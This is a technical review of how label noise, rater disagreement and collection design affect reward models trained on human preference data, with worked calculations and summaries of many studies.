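Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant", but these percentages make the losses look small because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If the best accuracy is 70%, guessing retains 71% of it. Retaining 95% would mean an accuracy of 66.5%, a modest loss, but retaining 78.9% would mean about 55%, and the model would have lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

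When Shen and colleagues reversed labels in the helpful-harmless data, Llama 2 Chat kept much more of its accuracy than the ordinary Llama 2 did. Its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset, so it may have learned from the original labels.

The losses are roughly what theory predicts. With 30% of labels reversed, close pairs need about six times as many labels for the same precision, which is equivalent to halving the data more than two and a half times. On SafeRLHF, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. This suggests a loss of roughly 6 to 12 points, and the models actually lost between 6% and 15% of their best accuracy.

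### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward. A model that gives the better answer a 51% probability scores the same as one that gives it 99%. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, usually without crossing it. They moved fastest in the helpful-harmless and LMSYS models, and the researchers suggest that the helpful-harmless labels may have had more noise to begin with.

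Reversing 30% of the labels improved calibration on UltraFeedback, where the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 18.3 to 8.6 points. This can happen when the original model is overconfident. Suppose a model gives 95% to answers that win 75% of the time. Reversing 30% of the labels pulls the 95% down to about 68%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 7. A model that started out well calibrated would get worse, because it would now give 62% to answers that win 80% of the time.

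When a developer uses the reward for further training, smaller margins make the trained system less likely to give the better answer. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their true reward margin is 1, and the penalty β is 0.5. With the true rewards, the trained system gives the better answer 88% of the time. With 30% of the labels reversed, the learned margin is 0.37, and the system gives the better answer 68% of the time.

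The developer could lower β to get back to 88%, but large margins have shrunk more than small ones. In the trained system, the odds against a very bad answer, one with a true margin of −5, would be about 22,000 to 1 with the true rewards but only 87 to 1 with the noisy rewards and the lower β. The system would therefore give that answer about 250 times as often, even though the noisy reward model still ranks every pair correctly.

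### Milder forms of corruption

Later experiments found similar robustness, but the same percentage of wrong labels can mean very different amounts of damage. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a third of the labels differed from the true ranking, but mostly on pairs where the answers were nearly equal. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted labels from a seven-level scale, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with 0 meaning about equal.

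Replacing a quarter of the labels with random levels did not change performance on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer. But only three of the seven levels favour the other answer, so this would reverse only about 11% of the choices. Replacing half the labels would reverse 21%, still well below the 30% in the earlier experiment.

They also shifted labels by one level. Performance hardly changed even when they shifted every label, which they attribute to the method adapting to systematic shifts. A simpler explanation may be that a one-level shift can turn "slightly better" into "about equal" but can't reverse a preference.

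### Why real errors behave differently

Flipping labels at random spreads errors evenly over easy and hard pairs, whereas people make more of their errors on hard pairs, where a wrong choice matters little because the answers are nearly equally good. In this respect, random flips are more damaging than real noise.

In another respect, experiments that reverse labels at random greatly understate the harm from rater error, because real errors can favour one kind of answer. Suppose 40% of the pairs in a dataset contain a flattering answer and a better, blunt one. Raters choose the flattering answer in 75% of these pairs and label all other pairs correctly, so 30% of all labels are wrong. The table compares this with reversing 30% of labels at random, assuming the reward model has enough data to learn the most common choice for each kind of pair.

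| Where the wrong labels are | Accuracy against correct labels | Accuracy against labels with the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 100% | 70% |
| Only on pairs with flattery | 60% | 90% |

A developer who tests on labels from the same raters would choose the second model, even though it prefers the flattering response in every pair that has one. So an experiment with random flips can't show that a dataset with a 30% error rate is safe to use. Reversing less than 30% of the labels can also change what a reward model learns, as Movva and colleagues showed by reversing only 1,000 labels that involved refusals.

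### Training on pairs that divide raters

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used real disagreement between raters rather than artificial errors. Stiennon and colleagues' summarization data include some pairs that many people judged. On one pair, 22 people split evenly between the two summaries, and on another, all 22 chose the same one. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a wide range, and one drawn at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each.

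On 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, the model trained on pairs with a range of agreement was the most accurate. The one trained on pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst, which makes sense because the label is arbitrary when raters split 11 to 11. Unanimous pairs were not the best training data either. Gooding and Mansoor argue that the two items in such a pair often differ in obvious ways, so a model can tell them apart without learning much about quality.

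The training sets also changed which qualities the models scored highly. The researchers compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
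| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

A developer who kept only unanimous pairs would get a model that follows factual consistency closely but does less well on coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. However, a random sample also contains a range of agreement, and the model trained on it has a correlation of 0.69 with factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on the set built to have a range. Each set had only 2,000 pairs, so much of this difference could come from which pairs were included. The sets also differed in how many people had judged each pair, which affects how reliable the labels are.

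Low agreement can mean that the labels are unreliable, that the two summaries are almost equally good, or both, and this experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Shen and colleagues tested a related idea by training on pairs whose answers differed most in meaning. This often helped their smallest model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. Larger models may therefore not need strongly contrasting pairs, although two answers can differ greatly in meaning and still be equally good.

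### Are 39% of the helpful-harmless labels wrong?

An alarming estimate of real noise comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for mislabelled data, on five datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
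| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% |
| Helpful-harmless | People | 38.97% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 47.77% |

Cleanlab flags an item when a classifier that wasn't trained on its label confidently predicts a different one. The classifier may be wrong, so a flagged label may be correct. Pan and colleagues don't name the classifier or report any check in which people judged the flagged items again.

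The sample count suggests a more serious problem. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 helpful-harmless samples, and 321,600 is exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in that dataset. The researchers' method also scores answers one at a time, so they probably treated each answer as a separate sample, labelled good if the rater chose it and bad if she rejected it. But a rater's choice shows only that she preferred one answer to the other. She may choose the less bad of two poor answers, and a classifier that correctly rates it as poor will then disagree with the "good" label, even though her choice was right.

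This effect could account for the whole estimate. Suppose raters always choose the better answer, and a classifier judges each answer separately, based on its exact quality. If the qualities of the two answers in a pair have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because some prompts are much easier than others, the classifier will contradict about 40% of the labels even though none is wrong. Cleanlab wouldn't flag all of these labels, but a real classifier would also make mistakes. Shen and colleagues report that the answers in helpful-harmless pairs are unusually alike.

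The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain a score for each answer, so it makes sense to ask whether a single answer is good or bad, and Cleanlab flagged few answers in them. It flagged many in the other two datasets, which record people's preferences between two answers.

OpenAssistant's reward model also provides direct evidence against a 39% rate of random error. If 39% of the labels had been reversed at random, no model could predict more than 61% of the labels in a test set with the same noise, but OpenAssistant's predicted 69%. A shared bias could affect 39% of the labels and still be predictable, but Cleanlab would tend to miss such errors because its classifier would learn them too. The helpful-harmless data surely contain many errors, since Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with its raters, but the 38.97% figure doesn't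 measure how many.

### Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

If a developer knows that each label flips with probability e, she can build this into the training loss. Let m be the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. With e = 0.2, the recorded choice is either a correct record of a preference for the chosen answer or a flipped record of the opposite preference:

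P(recorded choice) = 0.8σ(m) + 0.2σ(−m) = 0.2 + 0.6σ(m)

The corrected loss is therefore:

loss = −log[0.2 + 0.6σ(m)]

With enough data, the corrected loss restores the original margins. It fits a true margin of 1 as 1, whereas the ordinary loss would shrink it to 0.57. Christiano and colleagues used the same idea in 2017. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which makes e 0.05 because half of those random answers are right.

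The correction also reduces the influence of labels that look like mistakes. Suppose the reward model scores the rejected answer 5 points higher than the chosen one. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to the margin has a size of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, and training moves the margin toward the rater's choice. Under the corrected loss, the size is only 0.02, because a flipped label is a much more likely explanation than a real preference. But if the rater was right and the model wrong, the model will be slow to learn from the label.

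Pan and colleagues compared their own method with a loss correction of this type. They reversed 20% of the training labels in three datasets and tested on the original labels. With the correction, the reward model explained only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points more of the variance than with ordinary training. The noise rate was constant, as the correction assumes, so real noise would probably be harder to correct. The test also used labels that marked single answers as good or bad, instead of choices between two answers.

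### Why the labels don't reveal the flip rate

To use the corrected loss, a developer has to know e, but one label per pair isn't enough to find it. Suppose that, over many similar pairs, 70% of labels favour the more detailed answer. Each of these explanations predicts exactly that:

| Flip rate | Raters who really prefer the detailed answer | Labels that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
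| 20% | 83% | 70% |
| 30% | 100% | 70% |

More pairs of the same kind would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not help the developer choose between the rows. Assuming the flip rate is below one half, the developer can conclude only that it is no higher than 30%.

An assumption about how reward differences translate into preferences can distinguish flipped labels from smaller reward differences. Suppose answer A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. With a flip rate of 20%, A gets 64% of the labels against B, B gets 64% against C, and A gets 73% against C. In a Bradley-Terry model without flips, two steps of 64% would imply that A gets 76% against C. The 3-point gap is evidence of flips only if the Bradley-Terry model describes raters exactly. Otherwise, the gap may arise because people's preferences follow a slightly different curve.

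A developer could instead insert pairs with an obvious right answer and count how often raters choose the wrong one. This measures the flip rate on easy pairs, where people make the fewest errors, so she would have to assume that the rate is the same on hard pairs.

Repeated judgements by the same person give more information. If a rater has a fixed preference in each pair and her labels flip 20% of the time, she will repeat her choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found the same rate in a small retest. But raters who always made the same choice on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest would also repeat 68% of their choices. Estimating a single flip rate from a retest therefore requires assuming that the rate is the same for all pairs.

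### Training on the whole vote

A developer who has several ratings per pair can avoid choosing a flip rate by training on the soft label. If a share c of the raters chose answer A, and m is now A's reward minus B's, the loss is:

loss = −c · log σ(m) − (1 − c) · log σ(−m)

If two of three raters choose A, the loss with a soft label is lowest at a margin of 0.69, which gives A a probability of two-thirds. With the majority label, A counts as the certain winner, so training keeps pushing the margin up. Using soft labels assumes that the few raters who judge a pair represent the people whose approval matters. It doesn't remove flips, because a careless vote counts as much as any other.

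*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of label on real repeated ratings. The table gives results for two datasets and a 3-billion-parameter model. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

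| Training labels | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on PPE-P | Brier score on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels improved the predicted probabilities on PPE-P in both cases, but their effect on accuracy was mixed. With the MultiPref data, training on majority labels gave higher accuracy than soft labels on RewardBench, where one answer is usually clearly better, and lower accuracy on human preferences. The models trained on majority labels were so overconfident on PPE-P that predicting 50% every time would have given better Brier scores.

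The choice between soft and majority labels mattered more in further training. When the MultiPref reward models selected the best of several answers, which requires only a ranking, the two kinds of label did about equally well. When Fang and colleagues trained a system with PPO, which uses the size of the rewards, quality soon fell with majority labels. This supports the argument that accuracy can fail to reflect damage to the margins. However, Fang and colleagues measured quality with another reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have noticed the decline.

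### Predicting a variance as well as a mean

A soft label of 50% can mean that raters are indifferent or that they are strongly divided. In *Diverging Preferences*, the margins of reward models trained on every rater's label didn't distinguish the two cases.

A Gaussian reward model tries to keep these cases apart by giving each answer two numbers, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which stands for how much its value varies between raters or occasions. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is:

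Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which takes the place of the logistic function. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. Doubling the difference and both standard deviations leaves that percentage unchanged.

Fang and colleagues prove that choices alone can't distinguish these possibilities, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities the same. If the whole dataset had one scale, a developer could fix it by convention. But raters compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own scale, and with a single pair per prompt the data contain very little information about s. In the experiments, an ordinary Gaussian model did about as well as Bradley-Terry. Its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests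 that it hadn't separated them.

To solve this, the researchers add two labels per answer, recording whether its value exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the low one and 16% above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 2.

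Replacing Bradley-Terry on soft labels with threshold labels from a language model raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 80.4% for MultiPref and from 79.4% to 83.8% for HelpSteer3. On PPE-P, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2% for MultiPref and rose from 60.9% to 61.4% for HelpSteer3. Penalizing high variance when choosing answers also improved the quality of the selected answers, again as scored by another reward model.

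These gains may have little to do with variance. The threshold labels come from a capable judge and contain new information about which answers are good. None of the other models received them, so the comparison doesn't show whether a Bradley-Terry model with the same labels would have improved as much. Because no person supplied the threshold labels, the learned variance may also not match how much people disagree.

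Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, used a predicted standard deviation for a different purpose, to measure the reward model's uncertainty. Their model has several outputs, each with its own mean and standard deviation. Training uses a weighted combination of the reward from the output with the lowest standard deviation and the lowest reward from any output, which makes training more cautious where the outputs disagree. The researchers report better results than standard training on several benchmarks.

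They also showed that a reward model can give wrong scores even when its labels contain no errors. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, an error-free rater compared the best answer to each prompt with only two others. The reward model gave wrong scores to answers that never appeared in a comparison.

### Using the strength of a preference

When only one person rates each pair, their rating of how much better one answer is can replace a vote among several raters. Developers have used these ratings in several ways, choosing the numbers by hand each time. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin term to the loss, with larger margins for stronger preferences. Others have given strong preferences up to three times the weight of weak ones, or converted the ratings into soft labels, such as 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest.

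Afsharrad and colleagues let the training data determine them. Their model divides the range of possible margins with thresholds, one between each level and the next, and learns the thresholds together with the rewards. Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The probability that a rater calls A slightly better is:

σ(1.5 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1) = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24

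By the same method, 26% of raters call A better, 12% call it significantly better, 20% see no difference, and 18% prefer B. A stronger preference therefore counts as evidence for a larger margin. The method assumes that raters mean the same thing by "slightly better". If one rater uses it for differences that another would call "significantly better", a single set of thresholds fits neither rater.

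The researchers trained three language models on each of two datasets with real strength ratings, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, the best version of their method scored on average 2 to 5 points higher than each of the three improvised methods. But different improvised methods did well with different models, and the new method beat the best of them in only three of the six pairings of model and dataset. On a second benchmark, it did so in four of the six.

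It also made fewer mistakes on RewardBench than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that ignored strength, with 282 errors compared with 433. Its average margin on the pairs it got wrong was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary model. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that its mistakes are much less severe, but the two models may simply use different scales. If all its rewards are smaller by the same factor, an error of 0.5 could do as much harm as an error of 3.8 in the ordinary model. A fairer comparison would divide each model's average margin on the pairs it got wrong by its average margin on the pairs it got right.

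On 448 test pairs, the method predicted the exact level of preference 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. The strength ratings therefore contain information that a reward model can learn. These tests used real human labels but no repeated ones, so they can't show whether raters would give a pair the same strength rating a second time.

### Leaving out labels that don't fit

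A developer can also try to find and remove errors instead of correcting for them. Pan and colleagues do this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. One set contains the answers with their recorded labels, and the other contains the answers with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between a label and a prediction is small if the two answers have similar meanings and the label agrees with the prediction.

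If the developer expects 20% of the labels to be wrong, the method matches the 80% that are easiest to match and ignores the rest. It then updates the reward model and repeats the process. Suppose a dataset contains ten nearly identical refusals, nine labelled good and one labelled bad. The reward model will predict "good" for all ten, so the "bad" label is hard to match and the method will probably ignore it.

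This table shows the share of variance in the original labels that the models explained after training on data with 20% of the labels reversed:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Corrected loss | Best other method | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 8.7% | 11.6% | 27.5% | 30.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 39.5% | 40.9% | 45.6% | 46.1% |
| SafeRLHF | 64.2% | 66.8% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

Optimal transport did best on all three datasets, although its lead over the best of the many other methods was small. Pan and colleagues also trained two language models against the resulting rewards. Another language model judged them on three safety tests, where they scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher than models trained on the ordinary reward.

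All the noise in these tests was artificial. The researchers argue that real errors are concentrated in ambiguous prompts, but they reversed labels at fixed rates that didn't depend on the prompt or the answer. They also left out the helpful-harmless data, where they had estimated the most noise, and used the datasets with few flagged labels so they could treat the original labels as correct. Their method uses the same Cleanlab estimate to decide how much data to ignore. On the helpful-harmless data, it would have discarded 39% of the labels, many of which may be right.

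The method's main assumption is that answers with similar meanings deserve similar rewards. This fails when a small detail decides which answer is better, such as one wrong figure in a calculation. It also fails when raters share a bias. If most raters reward flattery, the method will remove the labels of the few who penalize it, because those labels don't fit the rest. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that errors with a consistent pattern could defeat the method. It would also remove the labels of a minority with stable tastes of its own, since any method that judges each label by its neighbours would treat them as mistakes.

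## Changing how ratings are collected

Corrections applied during training depend on guesses about which labels are wrong. While collecting labels, developers can change who rates the answers, what they rate, and how often. Few of these changes reduce random error, stable differences between raters, and shared bias all at once.

### Three raters on one pair, or one on each of three

A developer who can afford 3,000 labels can buy three for each of 1,000 pairs and keep the majority label, or buy one for each of 3,000 pairs.

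In the earlier dataset of equally hard pairs, a single label matches the more popular answer 84% of the time, and the majority of three labels matches it 93% of the time. Under the rule for random flips, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of an error-free label. Collecting three labels on each of 1,000 pairs gives 1,000 majority labels with e = 0.07, which are worth about 740 error-free labels. Collecting one label on each of 3,000 pairs gives 3,000 labels with e = 0.16, which are worth about 1,400, almost twice as many.

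Single labels do even better if raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. She then gets 460 informative labels from the first plan and 1,380 from the second.

New pairs may also cost money, for example if an expert has to write each prompt. When all pairs are equally hard, collecting three labels per pair is better only if preparing a pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a label.

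*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar result for testing. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. Taking the majority of three labels per item multiplies the better classifier's expected lead by at most 1.5. Using those labels to test three times as many items makes the lead √3 (about 1.73) times as large relative to chance variation. The result can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier. For example, if raters favour flattery and a reward model does too, their errors would raise its score, and neither one label per item nor a majority of three would reveal the problem.

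### When repeated labels are worth the price

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan and Lipton, 2017) also favours single labels for training if raters are good enough. In the experiments that Dorner and Hardt review, repeated labels helped some older learning methods when the labels were very noisy, but single labels on more examples worked better for fine-tuning language models when the label errors were realistic.

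One label per pair is therefore a sensible default for a reward model. Several labels per pair are worth paying for in training data if suitable pairs are scarce, or if the developer wants the model to learn how votes split. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that if a model's assumptions about the raters are right, it can learn faster and give better-calibrated probabilities when trained on all the separate labels rather than on majority labels. Majority labels are more robust when those assumptions are wrong.

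A developer can also buy extra labels only for items whose first labels leave the answer uncertain. In simulations, *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) used this method to label about 23% to 50% more images for the same money. The method suits images because they have a correct label. With preferences, it would spend much of the budget on pairs that split raters about evenly, where more votes would not produce a clear winner.

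*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) suggests first picking the best of several answers, to make each comparison more informative when human labels are scarce. A knockout tournament among N answers takes N − 1 comparisons; the paper's figure of about log₂ N is the number of rounds. Finding the best of eight answers therefore takes seven comparisons, so the extra effort can be considerable unless the best answer is obvious at a glance.

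The number of raters a test needs depends on what it measures. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations at Google based on ratings of toxicity, safety and similar qualities. Adding items helped more than adding raters when the test measured whether a model matches the majority vote. Tests of whether a model reproduces the range of opinion often needed more than ten raters per item. The underlying paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), found that on every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure.

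Tests need more raters when the same people rate many items, because one harsh rater then affects many results. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

When raters differ in stable ways, it is better to add raters than to collect more labels from each one. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), some error remains no matter how many labels a fixed group of raters provides, and the theoretical limit on error is lowest when many raters each provide one label. A developer who also wants to separate differences in taste from mistakes can collect repeated ratings on a few hundred sampled pairs and single labels on the rest.

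### Telling careful raters from careless ones

Removing raters who seem unreliable doesn't always improve a reward model, and it can exclude careful raters who only look unreliable because their tastes are unusual. In the summarization project, leaving out the raters who agreed least with others didn't help the reward model. Filtering inconsistent raters out of the PluriHarms data changed many verdicts on harm.

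Weighting raters by estimated quality has the same problem. Khetan and Lipton estimate each rater's quality from how often they disagree with the model's current predictions, retrain the model with those estimates, and repeat. This works even with one label per item, but raters with minority tastes lose influence because they disagree with the predictions more often.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies two other ways to check raters. In its model, a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. In the first method, an expert labels some of the same pairs. On three of four preference datasets, the developer would need expert labels for 100 to 500 pairs to tell a careful rater from a careless one with reasonable confidence. The fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These figures are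 lower limits, since they assume the developer knows how popular each answer is. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, having an expert check several hundred of them costs almost as much as having the expert label them all.

The second check is a hidden repeat, in which the rater sees the same pair again without warning. If a careful rater repeats her choice with probability 1 − δ/2, the overall chance of a match is:

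P(same choice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

The table applies this model to a case where a developer wants to tell a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of misjudging either. It also includes questions with a known answer, assuming a careful rater always gets them right.

| Check | Careful rater passes | 80% careful rater passes | Checks needed |
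|---|---|---|---|
| Match with an expert, if careful people agree 73% of the time | 73% | 68% | about 1,060 |
| Hidden repeat, if careful raters repeat 95% of choices | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| Hidden repeat, if careful raters repeat 68% of choices | 68% | 64% | about 1,900 |
| Known answer | 100% | 90% | about 30 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues favour hidden repeats because they expect careful raters to be consistent. The third row uses the 68% figure from the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If careful raters change their minds as often as raters did in that retest, hidden repeats are worse than expert checks.

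Known-answer questions need the fewest checks, but a rater may notice them. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that these questions should have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary pairs. In an experiment on Prolific, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual survey instruction to tick a particular box. The researchers used a reward model to choose the questions, so a developer who copies the method should have people check the answers. Otherwise, raters could fail for disagreeing with one of the reward model's biases.

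Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared two ways to pay raters based on these checks: a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, and linear pay, which rises with the share of checks passed. A bonus rewards extra care mainly when a rater is near the pass mark, whereas linear pay always rewards it. Because the developer can't observe care directly, she does worse than she would with perfect information. In theory, this loss shrinks as 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and 1/n with linear pay, where n is the number of checks. Quadrupling the checks would therefore cut the loss to a quarter with linear pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus.

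Both schemes pay raters for whatever the check measures. If pay depends on rating hidden repeats consistently, a rater can earn the maximum by always choosing the longer answer without reading either one. This kind of carelessness produces bias rather than random error, and the coin-toss model doesn't include it.

### NVIDIA's scores, comparisons and reasons

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected both scores and comparisons for the same pairs of answers. Three to five raters judged each pair. They first scored both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on rating generated videos, argues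 that forced choices add noise when the options are similar, though it is also hard to define how similar they must be to count as a tie.

For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three were more than two levels apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

The exclusions raised measured agreement without making any rater more reliable. A version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily was 0.489 for the raw judgements, 0.843 after the first exclusion and 0.878 after the second. If three raters picked among the six levels at random, their raw kappa would be 0. About 28% of pairs would still survive the first exclusion by chance, and kappa on those pairs would be about 0.83. After the second exclusion it would be 0.86. The final 0.878 is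 therefore almost no evidence that the raters were reliable, and 0.489 better describes how well they agreed.

The exclusions may still improve the training data by removing pairs with nearly arbitrary labels. But they also remove pairs on which two groups have firm, opposite preferences, and they do not remove any bias that the raters share.

Among NVIDIA's raters, the difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the preference between them. When the two scores were equal, raters still preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons showed differences that the five-point scale did not. Bansal and colleagues had found much more conflict between the two formats, but in their study different people did the scoring and the comparing. NVIDIA's raters compared the answers just after scoring them, and may have tried to be consistent.

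Wang and colleagues then trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on the different kinds of feedback:

| Training feedback | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by the winner | 88.1 |
| The same method without the reasons | 90.0 |

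Comparisons did about as well as scores when they included how strongly raters preferred the winner. The 0.3-point gap between them on RewardBench could easily be chance, because the benchmark has 2,985 pairs. Combining the two formats raised the benchmark result slightly, and ignoring preference strength lowered it. A model trained to write out the raters' reasons was less accurate than one trained only to name the winner. The reasons may still help developers find out what raters were rewarding, including biases the raters share.

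Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may be biased towards whichever answer they read last, or the second answers may have come from stronger models more often. Showing each pair in random order would prevent the bias problem and help to rule out the difference in models.

### Higher agreement without better raters

Measured agreement can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Raters in *IDEA* (2026) agreed 84.2% of the time overall and 91.4% on cases with a clear answer. Reporting only the clear cases would raise the agreement rate by about seven points without changing the ratings.

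*PairPref* (2026) revised situations in 107 of the 200 sampled pairs before two raters judged whether a stored preference applied to a situation. The raters agreed on 99.25% of judgements. The paper warns that this result describes the revised sample and doesn't show that the original 1,227 pairs were correct.

Agreement also depends on the scoring rule. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that six raters agreed exactly 69.3% of the time, and that grouping neighbouring levels of the scale raised agreement to 75.6%. The researchers had chosen these raters through a selection round, so a new group may agree less often.

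There is better evidence that a second pass really improves ratings. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.819 to 0.892 between people's first and second pass on a film-rating task, and from 0.685 to 0.731 on questions that mostly had a clear answer. People probably caught some of their own mistakes. There may be fewer mistakes to catch when people choose between two good answers, and a second pass won't correct a mistake that still seems right to the rater.

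### Specific criteria and expert raters

A developer can ask raters narrower questions to remove disagreements that come only from a vague word such as "helpful". *SoliReward* cites earlier work in which raters agreed about 89% of the time on yes-or-no checklists. Such figures are hard to compare with agreement on preferences, because raters will mostly agree on a checklist question with an obvious answer, even if the answer has little to do with quality.

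Narrow criteria aren't always easier to judge. *Autorubric* (2026) compared its reference labels for 50 conversations with a second set of labels. Kappa was 0.87 for naturalness and 0.78 for helpfulness, but 0.62 for factual accuracy and 0.51 for appropriate length. People can disagree about whether an answer is too brief even when they know its word count. The reference labels came from the process that created the conversations, so these results are a check on those labels rather than a clean measure of agreement between people.

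Expert raters can reduce a bias that comes from ignorance, such as a preference for confident but wrong answers. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) examined when better labels are worth their higher price, using five tasks with correct answers. A good label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, a mixture worked best with a few hundred dollars, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024. The prices were arbitrary, so the pattern is more useful than the exact amounts.

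Using expert raters won't remove every bias. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study knew the subject, but their choices still shifted strongly when the weaker answer became the longer one.

### Help from AI

An AI judge can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. A program that always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time, and several such programs will agree with one another.

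*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether clearer criteria improve AI judges, in a trial with an analysis fixed in advance. On a set of summaries, the judges agreed more with one another when given the clarified criteria than when given the original criteria or a control version containing random clauses. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, the rise in agreement among the judges was either too small to meet the trial's standard or undetectable.

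Many developers divide labeling between AI and people. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI system labels everything and flags doubtful labels for people to correct. If it gets 85% of labels right, people would ideally need to check only the other 15%, but the flags miss some errors. A further 10% of human checks nearly closed the resulting gap in performance on four of six datasets. This method works best when people can recognize errors, which is harder when the labels record personal taste.

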